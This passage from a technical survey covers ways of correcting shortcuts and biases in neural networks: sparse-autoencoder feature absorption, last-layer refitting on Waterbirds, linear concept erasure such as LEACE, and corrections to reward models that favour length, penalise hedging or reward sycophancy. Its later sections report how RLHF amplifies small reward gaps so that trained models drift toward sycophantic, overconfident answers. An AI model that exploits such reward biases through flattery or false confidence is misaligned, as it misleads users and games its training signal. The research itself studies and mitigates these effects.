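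Late changes to the training setting do not clearly separate mixed features. Karvonen's results on SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, depended on the SAE's design. TopK SAEs became better at tests that delete selected features to remove a property, but worse at changing one attribute of a thing, such as a city's location, without affecting others, such as the language its people speak. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty became better at changing a single attribute but worse on one of the deletion tests. Karvonen does not list absorption among the improvements.

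SAEs trained with the combined loss throughout disturbed the language model's predictions about as little as those that switched to it late, but scored lower on several tests, including the one for absorption. The order of training mattered here as well, and this time the late change gave better features. Karvonen cautions that the tests favor neatly separated features, while a language model's own features may be more entangled, so the lower-scoring SAEs could be more faithful.

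Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the SAE fixed and fine-tune the language model around it. They use low-rank adaptation, which freezes each weight matrix and trains two much thinner matrices whose product is added to it. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the adapted model with the SAE in place. After 15 million tokens, this removed 30–55% of the increase in prediction loss caused by inserting public SAEs into Gemma 2. Adapting only the layer just after the SAE achieved 88% of the reduction from adapting all the later layers.

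An adapter placed after the SAE cannot change which SAE features are active. Adapters in earlier layers can, because they change the activations that the SAE receives. Chen and colleagues adapted all the layers around a TopK SAE and compared the results on SAEBench:

| Test | Original model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a spurious correlation, best score | 0.448 | 0.526 |
| Disrupting detection of one chosen property, best score | 0.372 | 0.412 |
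| Detecting a property from a single SAE feature | 0.732 | 0.760 |
| Interpretability, as judged by a language model | 0.832 | 0.830 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.210 |

The adapted model was easier to edit through its SAE, but absorption was essentially unchanged. The method also has a drawback for interpretability, because researchers study a slightly different model from the one they started with.

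Training an SAE to preserve the model's predictions gives it no direct information about which true features it has blended. Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which supplies some of that information by tying part of the SAE to directions researchers already know. This substantially improved the recovery of true features in artificial data, but researchers can use it only if they have found some reliable directions by other means.

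## Refitting the last layer or deleting a direction

An SAE that has learned blended features may be hard to repair because the right directions are missing. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can be easier to repair, because it may have learned the right directions alongside the shortcut and only weighted them badly in its last layer. If so, a developer can keep the whole representation and fit a new last layer.

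### Birds on the wrong background

The best-known evidence comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). Its main example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs combined with new backgrounds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, so a model can use the background as a shortcut. The two matching groups contain 3,498 and 1,057 images, and the two mismatched groups contain only 184 and 56.

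A ResNet-50 image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, reached an average accuracy of 98.1% after standard training on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, was 74.9%.

To find out whether such networks had learned anything about birds, the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy was then 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Even a network that had never seen a mismatched image during training got 94% on grey backgrounds, but only 38.4% on ordinary test images. The class scores for an image were roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background, so the networks made errors when the background score outweighed the bird score.

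The repair, called deep feature reweighting, fits a new last layer by logistic regression on held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues kept every held-out image from the smallest group and sampled the same number from each of the others. They compared the result with group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on the group where it performs worst and needs group labels for all the training data.

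| Dataset and task | Shortcut | Worst group, standard training | After refitting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI: whether two sentences contradict each other | Words such as "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | Mentions of demographic groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

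The refit lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds to 94.2% because the background helps classify the common groups. Once the activations are stored, fitting a new last layer on 1.2 million images takes only minutes on one GPU.

### Where the useful features come from

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) uses last-layer refitting to compare the features that different networks learn. If two networks get the same kind of new last layer, fitted on the same balanced data, any remaining difference in performance should come from their features.

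Before the last layer was refitted, group DRO reached 90.6% accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 68.8% for standard training. After refitting, group DRO reached 90% and standard training 91.1%. On all six datasets, no method designed for robustness beat standard training by more than one or two points after the refit, so these methods had mostly learned a better last layer. Accuracy before the refit could even be misleading about the features. On CelebA, training without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) gave the worst result before refitting and the best one after it.

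The choice of architecture and pretraining mattered much more. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds with only a new last layer trained on that dataset. A larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the same birds, reached 94% this way, and training the whole network on Waterbirds added only 0.3 points.

The repair on Waterbirds worked largely because the network had already learned the bird features in pretraining. When Chew and Wang (2026) trained a smaller network from random weights in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, refitting raised its worst-group accuracy only from 67.4% to 73.3%. Group DRO reached 76.7%, which suggests that Waterbirds, with fewer than 5,000 training images, is too small for a network to learn much about birds from it.

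### What a new readout cannot reach

Kirichenko and colleagues found a limit to refitting, using images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label in every training image, a new readout could not recover the vehicle well. When the digit predicted the label correctly in 99% of them, the new readout did almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. With easier bottom halves, such as pictures of clothing, refitting worked even when the digit always predicted the label.

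Refitting also only partly corrected an ImageNet classifier's bias towards texture. When an image had the shape of one object and the texture of another, the classifier classified it by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34%. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

In other cases the network has the right feature but mixes it with the shortcut before the readout. Chew and Wang traced this to average pooling, a step near the end of many image classifiers. Each late feature map records how strongly one pattern appears at each place in the image. In a network trained on small photographs joined to digits, a single map often responded to the digit in one place and the object in another. Pooling averages the map into one number, so the readout can't separate the object's contribution from the digit's.

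To measure the effect, they swapped either the object or the digit for another and recorded how much the network's output changed. The object's share of the total change was 70% after standard training and 82% after refitting. Retraining the last convolutional layer as well raised it only to 86%. When they replaced the averaging with a small trained module that chooses which places in the image to use, the share rose to 95%, about the same as in a network trained on data where the digit was uninformative. The earlier layers stayed frozen, so they already contained the needed information, but using it fully required changing the averaging step before the refitted layer. The module gave no advantage when the shortcut was the digit's colour, because colour and shape occupy the same place.

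Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, divide the damage from a shortcut into a part that a better readout can repair and a part that it can't. Let er(features, readout) be the error rate on clean test data. Then

er(skewed, skewed) − er(clean, clean) = [er(skewed, skewed) − er(skewed, clean)] + [er(skewed, clean) − er(clean, clean)]

where "skewed" means trained on data with the shortcut and "clean" means trained without it. The first bracket is the gain from putting a clean readout on the skewed features. The second is what remains, which they call forgetting of the core features. It plays the same role as the error left over in the frozen-direction test for SAEs.

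They applied the same idea to every block of layers in four image architectures and found that no single block accounted for all the damage. Early layers contributed mostly by picking up the shortcut, and later layers mostly by losing the features that would have worked without it. The pattern varied so much between datasets and architectures that they advise against a general rule about which layers to repair. However, they trained the replacement layers alongside the rest of the network, so the results don't directly measure what a refit after training would achieve.

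A developer can test whether refitting the readout is enough by trying it. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) reports such a test on models that detect shadows in overhead images and do worse in cities that were not in their training data. The researchers froze each model's encoder and retrained its decoder, a much larger readout than a single layer, on about 110 images from the new city. Two of the three models recovered. The third recovered only when they froze the decoder and retrained the encoder. Retraining the encoder made one of the first two models perform worse, because the frozen decoder no longer fitted the features it received.

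Refitting the last layer may work less well on medical images than on images of birds. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that refitting could raise worst-group accuracy but left the model susceptible to spurious correlations. Izmailov and colleagues also had little success with refitting on chest X-rays, though they suspect that the original last layer already weighted the features well.

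### The data for the refit

Some researchers had reported that refitting the last layer helps even when the refitting data are as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that a subtle effect of gradient descent was responsible, but found no support for this. They then varied the balance of the two datasets separately, from 20 majority examples per minority example to equal numbers. Refitting gave significant gains only when the refitting data were better balanced than the training data, and it did harm when the refitting data were less balanced.

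The methods that had seemed to work without group labels were balancing the groups indirectly. One gives more weight to examples the original model gets wrong, many of which come from minority groups when the model relies on a shortcut. This helps a developer who can't label the groups, but only if the data includes some minority examples.

Even with good data, a new linear readout is biased towards whatever varies most in the activations. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on squared weights. If the shortcut's values are five times as large as the real feature's, the readout needs only a fifth of the weight to get the same effect, and the penalty is 25 times smaller. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) remove this bias by first whitening the activations, which means rescaling and decorrelating them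 so that every direction has the same variance. Whitening needs no group labels and can also improve deep feature reweighting. But it amplifies directions that contain mostly noise, which becomes a problem when there are about as many features as examples.

Refitting the last layer can correct a model's reliance on a shortcut if the final activations contain the needed feature, a linear readout can separate that feature from the shortcut, and the developer has enough examples where the two predict different labels.

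### Deleting a direction

A developer may instead know which property the model should not use, such as a person's gender, and try to remove it from the activations. This requires labels for the unwanted property but not for the task.

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative null-space projection. The developer trains a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations x. If w is the classifier's direction, scaled to length 1, the projection replaces x with

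x′ = x − (w·x)w

Now w·x′ is zero for every input, so this classifier can no longer distinguish men from women, but another one might. Suppose the activations are two numbers, and the averages for men and women differ by 1 in both. The first number has little noise and the second has a lot, so the classifier relies almost entirely on the first. Deleting the classifier's direction leaves the second number, whose averages for men and women still differ. The method therefore trains a new classifier on what remains, deletes its direction too, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than chance.

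Each round also deletes anything else the network had stored along that direction. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that the activations shrink with each round and would eventually reach zero.

In the example, one projection is enough if it deletes the direction between the two averages, (1, 1), instead of the classifier's direction. Only the difference between the two numbers then remains, and its average is the same for men and women. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and it changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

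*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives the version that changes the activations least. With μ for the mean of the activations and Σ for their covariance matrix (assumed invertible here), it computes

x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Read from the right, the formula centres and whitens the activations, uses P to project them onto the difference between the group averages, undoes the whitening, and subtracts the result from x. Of all corrections that consist of a linear map plus a constant, this one makes the group averages equal with the smallest mean squared change.

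### What the guarantee covers

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) states LEACE's guarantee that, after erasure, no linear predictor of the property has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, such as the logistic loss or squared error.

If the two groups have the same average activations, any linear score has the same average in both. With a convex loss, replacing each score with its group's average can't increase the expected loss. Since the two averages are equal, this gives everyone the same score, so a constant does at least as well as the original score.

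The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose a score is always 0 in group A, while in group B it is 1 for 90% of people and −9 for the rest. Both averages are 0, so a logistic regression can't use the score to tell the groups apart, but the rule "above 0.5 means group B" is right 95% of the time if the groups are equally large. The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear predictors either. If the score in group B is instead 1 or −1 with equal probability, squaring it separates the groups perfectly. He and colleagues add that the averages are exactly equal only in the data used to fit the correction and may differ in new data.

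LEACE can also leave a property linearly readable among people who are alike in another respect. He and colleagues studied chest X-ray representations that a hospital might share for diagnosing a collapsed lung. The representations should not reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, which is a common treatment for that condition. Suppose 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung and 10% of the others do. Let m₁ be the average activations for a collapsed lung and m₀ the average otherwise, and suppose that neither depends on the tube once the diagnosis is known. The averages with and without a tube then differ by

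(0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀) − (0.1m₁ + 0.9m₀) = 0.7(m₁ − m₀)

This is zero only if m₁ = m₀, and then no linear readout can make the diagnosis. LEACE always makes the overall averages equal, so it must either destroy the linear signal for the diagnosis or leave a difference between patients with and without a tube who have the same diagnosis. In the experiments, the tube remained detectable within each diagnosis. The researchers' variant removes the differences within each diagnosis instead of the overall difference. It recovered most of the diagnostic performance that LEACE lost, with about the same leakage.

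### Bias that comes back

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, had shown earlier that much of a bias can remain after a deletion. They examined two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings. Both greatly reduced the bias as usually defined, by how far a word leans towards one gender. But the distances between the supposedly neutral words still reflected the bias, and Gonen and Goldberg could recover it from them. For example, "nurse" may lose its component along the gender direction and still have other stereotypically female occupations as its nearest neighbours, because those words are similar in many other directions too.

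A model's decisions can also become fairer while the bias in its representation stays. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies. For each occupation, they calculated the gap between how often the model correctly classified the women in it and how often it correctly classified the men. They then measured how strongly this gap correlated with the share of women in the occupation.

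After ordinary fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.76. Fine-tuning on a subset with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation lowered it to 0.32. The researchers then froze the language model and refitted only the classification layer on the original, unbalanced data. The correlation rose to 0.70, close to the 0.78 of a model that had never been debiased, but one of their other measures of bias barely rose.

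The balanced data had evidently changed the readout more than the representation. In a further test, Orgad and colleagues trained only a classification layer on the balanced subset, without fine-tuning RoBERTa. The correlation was just 0.15, although the representation could not have changed.

Other debiasing changed more of the representation itself. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, they added copies of the training examples with male entities replaced by female ones. This cut the performance gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 6.6 points to 2.3. After a refit on the original data, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the model without debiasing. More of the bias tended to come back where a trained classifier could easily extract gender from the frozen representation.

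### Fairer decisions that use more information about gender

Training for fair decisions can even make the protected attribute easier to predict from a network's last layer. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained networks on celebrity photographs to satisfy demographic parity, which requires the same share of positive predictions in every group. They added a penalty for unequal shares to the loss and tried 12 penalty strengths for each of 72 pairs of target and protected attributes. Then they froze each network and fitted a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from the network's last layer.

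In 71 of the 72 experiments, the attribute tended to become easier to read as the penalty increased, and the trend was statistically significant in 62 of them. When the network had to predict whether a face was labeled attractive, the linear classifier's accuracy at identifying gender rose by more than eight points, to 98%.

This makes sense if the network equalizes the shares by raising one group's scores and lowering the other's, since that requires information about who belongs to which group. Lohaus and colleagues built a network that makes this adjustment explicitly. One readout f predicts the target, another readout g predicts the group, and the final score is f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂, with the two constants chosen to equalize the shares. On some tasks, its decisions closely matched those of the networks trained with the penalty. The researchers argue that both therefore treat people differently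 according to group, which US law often forbids even as a remedy. They don't expect the same result from methods that train the representation to contain no information about the group.

### When changing the behaviour is enough

One could argue that this matters only if someone refits the readout, because a classifier that treats men and women alike does so regardless of what others could extract from its activations. Orgad and colleagues partly agree, saying that such debiasing can be trusted if used with care.

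The same reasoning applies to the repaired Waterbirds classifier, which still has all its background features but gives them little weight in the new readout. This is enough if the developer keeps the network and readout together, uses them for the same task and tests them on the groups that matter. Deleting the features could even do harm, because it might also remove some of the network's information about birds.

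The reply fails when the readout changes. A hospital that shares its activations can't control what recipients train on them. A company that reuses a debiased language model for another task has to fit a new readout, probably on data with the old imbalance. Further fine-tuning can also change the readout, which raises the same concern about capabilities that safety training has suppressed.

When a direction is deleted in the middle of a network, the guarantee of LEACE doesn't apply to what the later layers compute, because those layers are nonlinear. If training continues, they can also learn to use whatever information the deletion left. Before relying on such a repair, a developer can freeze the representation, refit the readout on biased data as Orgad and colleagues did, and measure how much of the bias returns.

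## Subtracting a known bias from a reward model

In the earlier example of a score that mixed quality with length, the developer could recover the quality by subtracting half the length because the weights were known. Developers of real reward models don't know how heavily length counts, so they have to estimate it, either from the scores alone or from the model's activations.

### How length becomes a shortcut

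The Bradley–Terry loss for a pair of answers is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the preferred answer's lead in score and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). The loss is 0.13 when the preferred answer is ahead by 2, 0.69 when the scores are equal and 2.13 when the preferred answer is behind by 2. Gradient descent pushes Δ up in proportion to 1 − σ(Δ), which is 0.88 when the preferred answer is behind by 2 and 0.12 when it is ahead by 2.

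This loss has no term for quality. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, perhaps because thorough answers tend to be long. A model that can detect only which answer is longer minimises the loss when σ(Δ) = 0.6, which gives the longer answer a bonus of 0.41. A model that recognises thoroughness needs a smaller length bonus, but length is much easier to detect, and in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof gradient descent learned the easy feature first.

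Reward models can also exaggerate a weak pattern in their data. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 training pairs and found that when only one of the two answers used a list format, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. They also rewrote other answers to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest much the same. On average, these features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices between the two versions and at +0.36 with a reward model's.

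### Estimating the bias from the scores

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a reward model's score has two parts:

r(x) = r\*(x) + b(|x|)

Here x is a prompt with its answer, r\* is the score without the bias, and b is a bias that depends only on the answer's length |x|. To correct a comparison between two answers, one estimates the difference in b between their lengths and subtracts it from the difference in their scores.

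The estimate of b at a given length is roughly the average score of answers of about that length. The method needs many scored answers but no human labels. To get a smooth estimate, Huang and colleagues use local regression. For each length, they fit a straight line to the scores of the answers closest in length, giving the nearest ones the most weight, and use the line's value at that length. They repeat the fit with less weight on outliers. Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

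Suppose answer A has 300 characters and a score of 2.0, while answer B has 1,500 characters and a score of 2.6. The original model gives B a 65% chance of being the better answer. If answers of about 300 characters score 1.2 on average and answers of about 1,500 characters score 2.2, B's estimated advantage from length is 1.0. Subtracting this from the original difference of 0.6 gives −0.4, so A now ranks first, with a 60% chance of being the better answer.

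Huang and colleagues tested the correction on 33 reward models with RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Local regression alone raised the average benchmark score by about 2.9 points, and first subtracting a small fixed penalty per character increased the gain to 3.11 points. A few models got worse, by about one point at most. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

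RewardBench favours this correction, though, because choosing the shorter answer is right 60% of the time on the whole benchmark and 90% on one of its hardest parts. Overcorrecting can therefore raise accuracy, which was highest when Huang and colleagues subtracted 1.4 times the estimated bias.

Their tests in downstream training are more informative. Two language models each generated five answers to about 60,000 prompts. The researchers trained each model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, using either the original or the corrected scores. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of a reference model, adjusting statistically for length.

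| Language model and reward model | Win rate with original scores | Win rate with corrected scores | Change in average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8% | 51.4% | 2,404 to 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0% | 50.5% | 2,438 to 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8% | 69.5% | 2,365 to 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.2% | 70.5% | 2,106 to 1,780 |

Training also lowered the models' average on eight standard benchmarks, but by less with the corrected scores.

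### When quality varies with length

The average score at a given length combines the bias with the average true quality at that length, and the correction subtracts both. Huang and colleagues therefore have to assume that average true quality does not vary with length.

In the example, the average score rises by 1.0 between 300 and 1,500 characters. Several combinations of quality and bias could produce that rise:

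| Rise in average quality | Rise in bias | True lead of B over A | Corrected lead of B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| −0.4 | 1.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

In the second row, the original model correctly ranked B first, and the correction reverses that ranking by subtracting 0.5 of real quality. In the third row, longer answers are worse on average, so the correction is too weak. Multiplying it by 1.4 would make it exact. RewardBench resembles this case.

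The scores and lengths are the same in all three rows, so a developer could not work out which row applies even from an unlimited number of scored answers. This is another identification problem, and solving it requires outside information, such as human judgments of answers that differ only in length. Huang and colleagues let the user set the multiplier, for example when every prompt asks for a concise answer.

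### Deleting a bias direction

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, estimate the bias from a reward model's activations instead. They collect pairs of examples that differ in the unwanted property, such as a long and a short correct answer to the same question. For each example, they take the final layer's activations h at the last token. The difference between the two groups' averages, scaled to length 1, gives the bias direction p. They then delete this direction with a single null-space projection. If the readout is linear with weights w, the score changes from w·h to

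w·h − (p·h)(w·p)

So this correction also subtracts from the score. The amount is p·h, the activations' component along p, times w·p, the readout's weight on that direction. If w·p is 0.5, a long answer with p·h = 3 loses 1.5 points and a short one with p·h = 1 loses 0.5. The deletion happens just before the readout, so no later layer can rebuild the bias from what remains.

Fein and colleagues tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa. For many school maths problems, they compared an incorrect answer with a correct answer of similar length, and with a version of the correct answer almost three times as long. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the correct answer scored higher.

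| Reward model | Concise correct answer, before and after deletion | Long correct answer, before and after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model has the classic length bias, which accounted for almost all of its 83.7% accuracy. After the bias is deleted, the model does no better than chance because it had never learned to judge these answers.

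The four recent models have the opposite fault. They penalise correct answers for being long, after their developers chose training data to prevent a preference for verbosity. Deleting the direction removed most of this penalty in three of the models, but less than a third of it in Skywork-Llama-8B.

A developer who looked only at the overall correlation between score and length would have corrected these models in the wrong direction. On RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, AllenAI-Llama-8B's scores had a correlation of 0.37 with length, which looks like a preference for long answers. The deletion made the model fairer to long correct answers but raised that correlation to 0.44. Average accuracy on the benchmark across the five reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

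### Choosing the best of many answers

In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N answers to one prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only differences among answers to the same prompt affect the choice, but Huang and colleagues estimate the bias from answers to all prompts together.

Suppose the answers to an easy question have 100 and 200 words and both score 4, while the answers to a hard question have 300 and 400 words and both score 1. Within each question, length doesn't affect the score. But a straight line fitted to all four answers falls by 1.2 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line puts the longer answer 1.2 points ahead on both questions, so the correction creates a length bias.

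Fein and colleagues compared the two corrections with 64 answers per prompt. On general instructions, local regression reduced the average strength of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. The correlation among answers to the same prompt did not improve:

| Average over five reward models | No correction | Local regression | Deleted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of correlation within a prompt, instructions | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
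| Strength of correlation within a prompt, maths | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy of the chosen answer, maths | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

On the maths problems, all five reward models favoured longer answers after the regression. We would expect this if harder problems get longer answers and lower scores, as in the example. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost the most accuracy, falling from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The comparison somewhat favours the deletion, because Fein and colleagues estimated its direction from long and short answers to the same prompt, whereas the regression pooled answers across prompts. A regression on differences within each prompt might have done better. The deletion also did not help every model. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, the answers to general instructions chosen after the deletion won only 46% of comparisons against those chosen without a correction.

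### Uncertainty and position

Reward models also tend to penalise expressions of doubt. When Fein and colleagues began correct answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", the share of comparisons they won against incorrect answers fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After the researchers deleted the direction for hedging, the average penalty was close to zero.

The deletion also revealed a useful difference in how Skywork-Llama-8B scored hedged answers to exam questions it could answer and those it got wrong. Before the deletion, it scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time on questions it could answer and 98.6% of the time on those it got wrong. Afterwards, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%, so the model tended to favour hedging when its own judgment was unreliable.

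Removing too much can destroy such information. In another test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether its judgment was correct. Fully deleting the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Deleting them at half strength left Skywork-Llama-8B at 0.35.

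Fein and colleagues also include position bias among the biases that a linear correction can reduce, but their results are mixed. They moved the correct option between positions A, B, C and D in multiple-choice maths questions and measured how much accuracy varied. With the correction, the standard deviation fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa and from 10.8 to 7.9 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but stayed at about 7.6 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

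### Sycophancy and model style

To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a user's suggested answer to each question. Wrong suggestions made the reward models favour the wrong answer on 24% to 63% of the questions they had judged correctly without a suggestion, depending on the model.

Deleting the direction for agreement reduced how often models followed wrong suggestions in many cases, but it also removed helpful agreement. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B followed wrong suggestions 16.0% of the time after the deletion, down from 36.5%. When the model had been wrong and the user suggested the right answer, it accepted the suggestion 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%. On maths, AllenAI-Llama-8B followed wrong suggestions more often after the deletion (88.7% instead of 75.6%) and accepted helpful ones far less often (27.6% instead of 96.3%).

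A separate test suggests why. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the final activations and measured how often they ranked a random example of one class above a random example of the other, where 50% is chance. The result was over 99% for long versus short answers in the four recent models, but only 49–77% for agreement with a wrong versus a right suggestion across the five models. The two kinds of agreement are hard to separate linearly, so a deletion removes both.

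Reward models also respond to the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues calculated how much more predictable each answer was to one language model than to nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations were weak on average (about 0.1), but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37.

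The researchers class style as resistant to a linear correction, though their evidence for this is weaker than for sycophancy. Their classifiers could partly detect style (66–85%), and deleting one direction lowered this to 53–62%. For length, the range after one deletion was 51–77%. The remaining dependence on style may be nonlinear, but this test alone doesn't clearly separate style from the biases they could correct.

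### What optimisation does to a leftover bias

A small leftover bias may change few rankings on a benchmark and still have a large effect when a language model trains on the scores. Developers usually maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal solution to this problem, in which the probability of an answer y is proportional to

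p₀(y) · e^(βr(y))

where p₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, r(y) its reward and β the strength of optimisation.

Suppose sycophantic answers have the same spread of scores as honest ones, except that each score is 0.2 higher. In a Bradley–Terry comparison between two answers that would otherwise score the same, this gap raises the probability that the sycophantic one is preferred from 50% to 55%. In training, the gap multiplies the odds of a sycophantic answer by e^(0.2β). If the starting model gives such answers 30% of the time, the share becomes 34% at β = 1, 54% at β = 5, 76% at β = 10 and 96% at β = 20. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps are common and that the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

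Equalising the average scores does not fully solve the problem. Suppose every honest answer scores 0, while a tenth of sycophantic answers score 2 and the rest score −0.22. Both averages are zero, but at β = 2 training multiplies the odds of sycophancy by about 6, raising its share from 30% to 72%. The gap between averages determines the direction of drift only when optimisation is weak. Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter most. Best-of-N sampling also favours high scores. With 64 answers, there is a 96% chance that the chosen one comes from the top 5% of the score distribution. Corrections that equalise averages, such as deleting a difference of means, can still leave a gap between the top scores.

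Removing one bias can also push the language model towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning against Skywork-Llama-8B, subtracting a fixed penalty for length from the reward. They ran each setting four times.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length (tokens) | Average stated confidence | Accuracy on open trivia questions | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
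|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on open questions. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the length penalty discouraged hedging, which reward models already score too low. They did not test this explanation directly. The accuracy of 41% also has a wide confidence interval (29% to 52%). Training without the penalty barely changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty seems to be the cause.

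They also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can always tell a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Suppose a score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and a correction removes length. Removing the reward for length lowers the quality that training produces if long answers from the language model being trained tend to be better, and raises it if they tend to be worse. A benchmark made up of other models' answers gives the same result in both cases.

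Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected reward for best-of-N sampling or a short training run, then checking the resulting answers for accuracy and for biases the correction did not target. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough of this evidence to show that a correction had succeeded.

### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

A developer can also fine-tune the reward model on examples that contradict the shortcut. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given bias, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. They then fine-tuned reward models to score the original preferred answer above the rewritten one, mixing in ordinary pairs to limit side effects.

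On their test pairs, the reward models' choices had conflicted with those of most human judges 39.4% of the time. After the fine-tuning, this fell to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench. The improvement was uneven:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

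Each feature had only 100 test pairs with human judgments, so the three smaller changes could be partly noise. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, because the original models had favoured flattering answers less often than people did and had favoured lists about as often as people did. Their new pairs always put the added feature in the losing answer, which teaches a model that less of it is always better. The recent models that penalise long correct answers may have learned a similar rule from their curated data.

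Nobody has compared all three corrections on the same models and tests. Local regression takes the least work but needs a measurable quantity, such as length. Deleting a direction takes a few hundred contrasting examples and access to the activations. Retraining takes more data and computation, but it can change the learned directions. It could therefore, in principle, teach a model to tell helpful agreement from sycophancy, but the data would have to include both users who are right and users who are wrong, with the correct answer preferred in each case.

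## Training away a bias inherited from the base model

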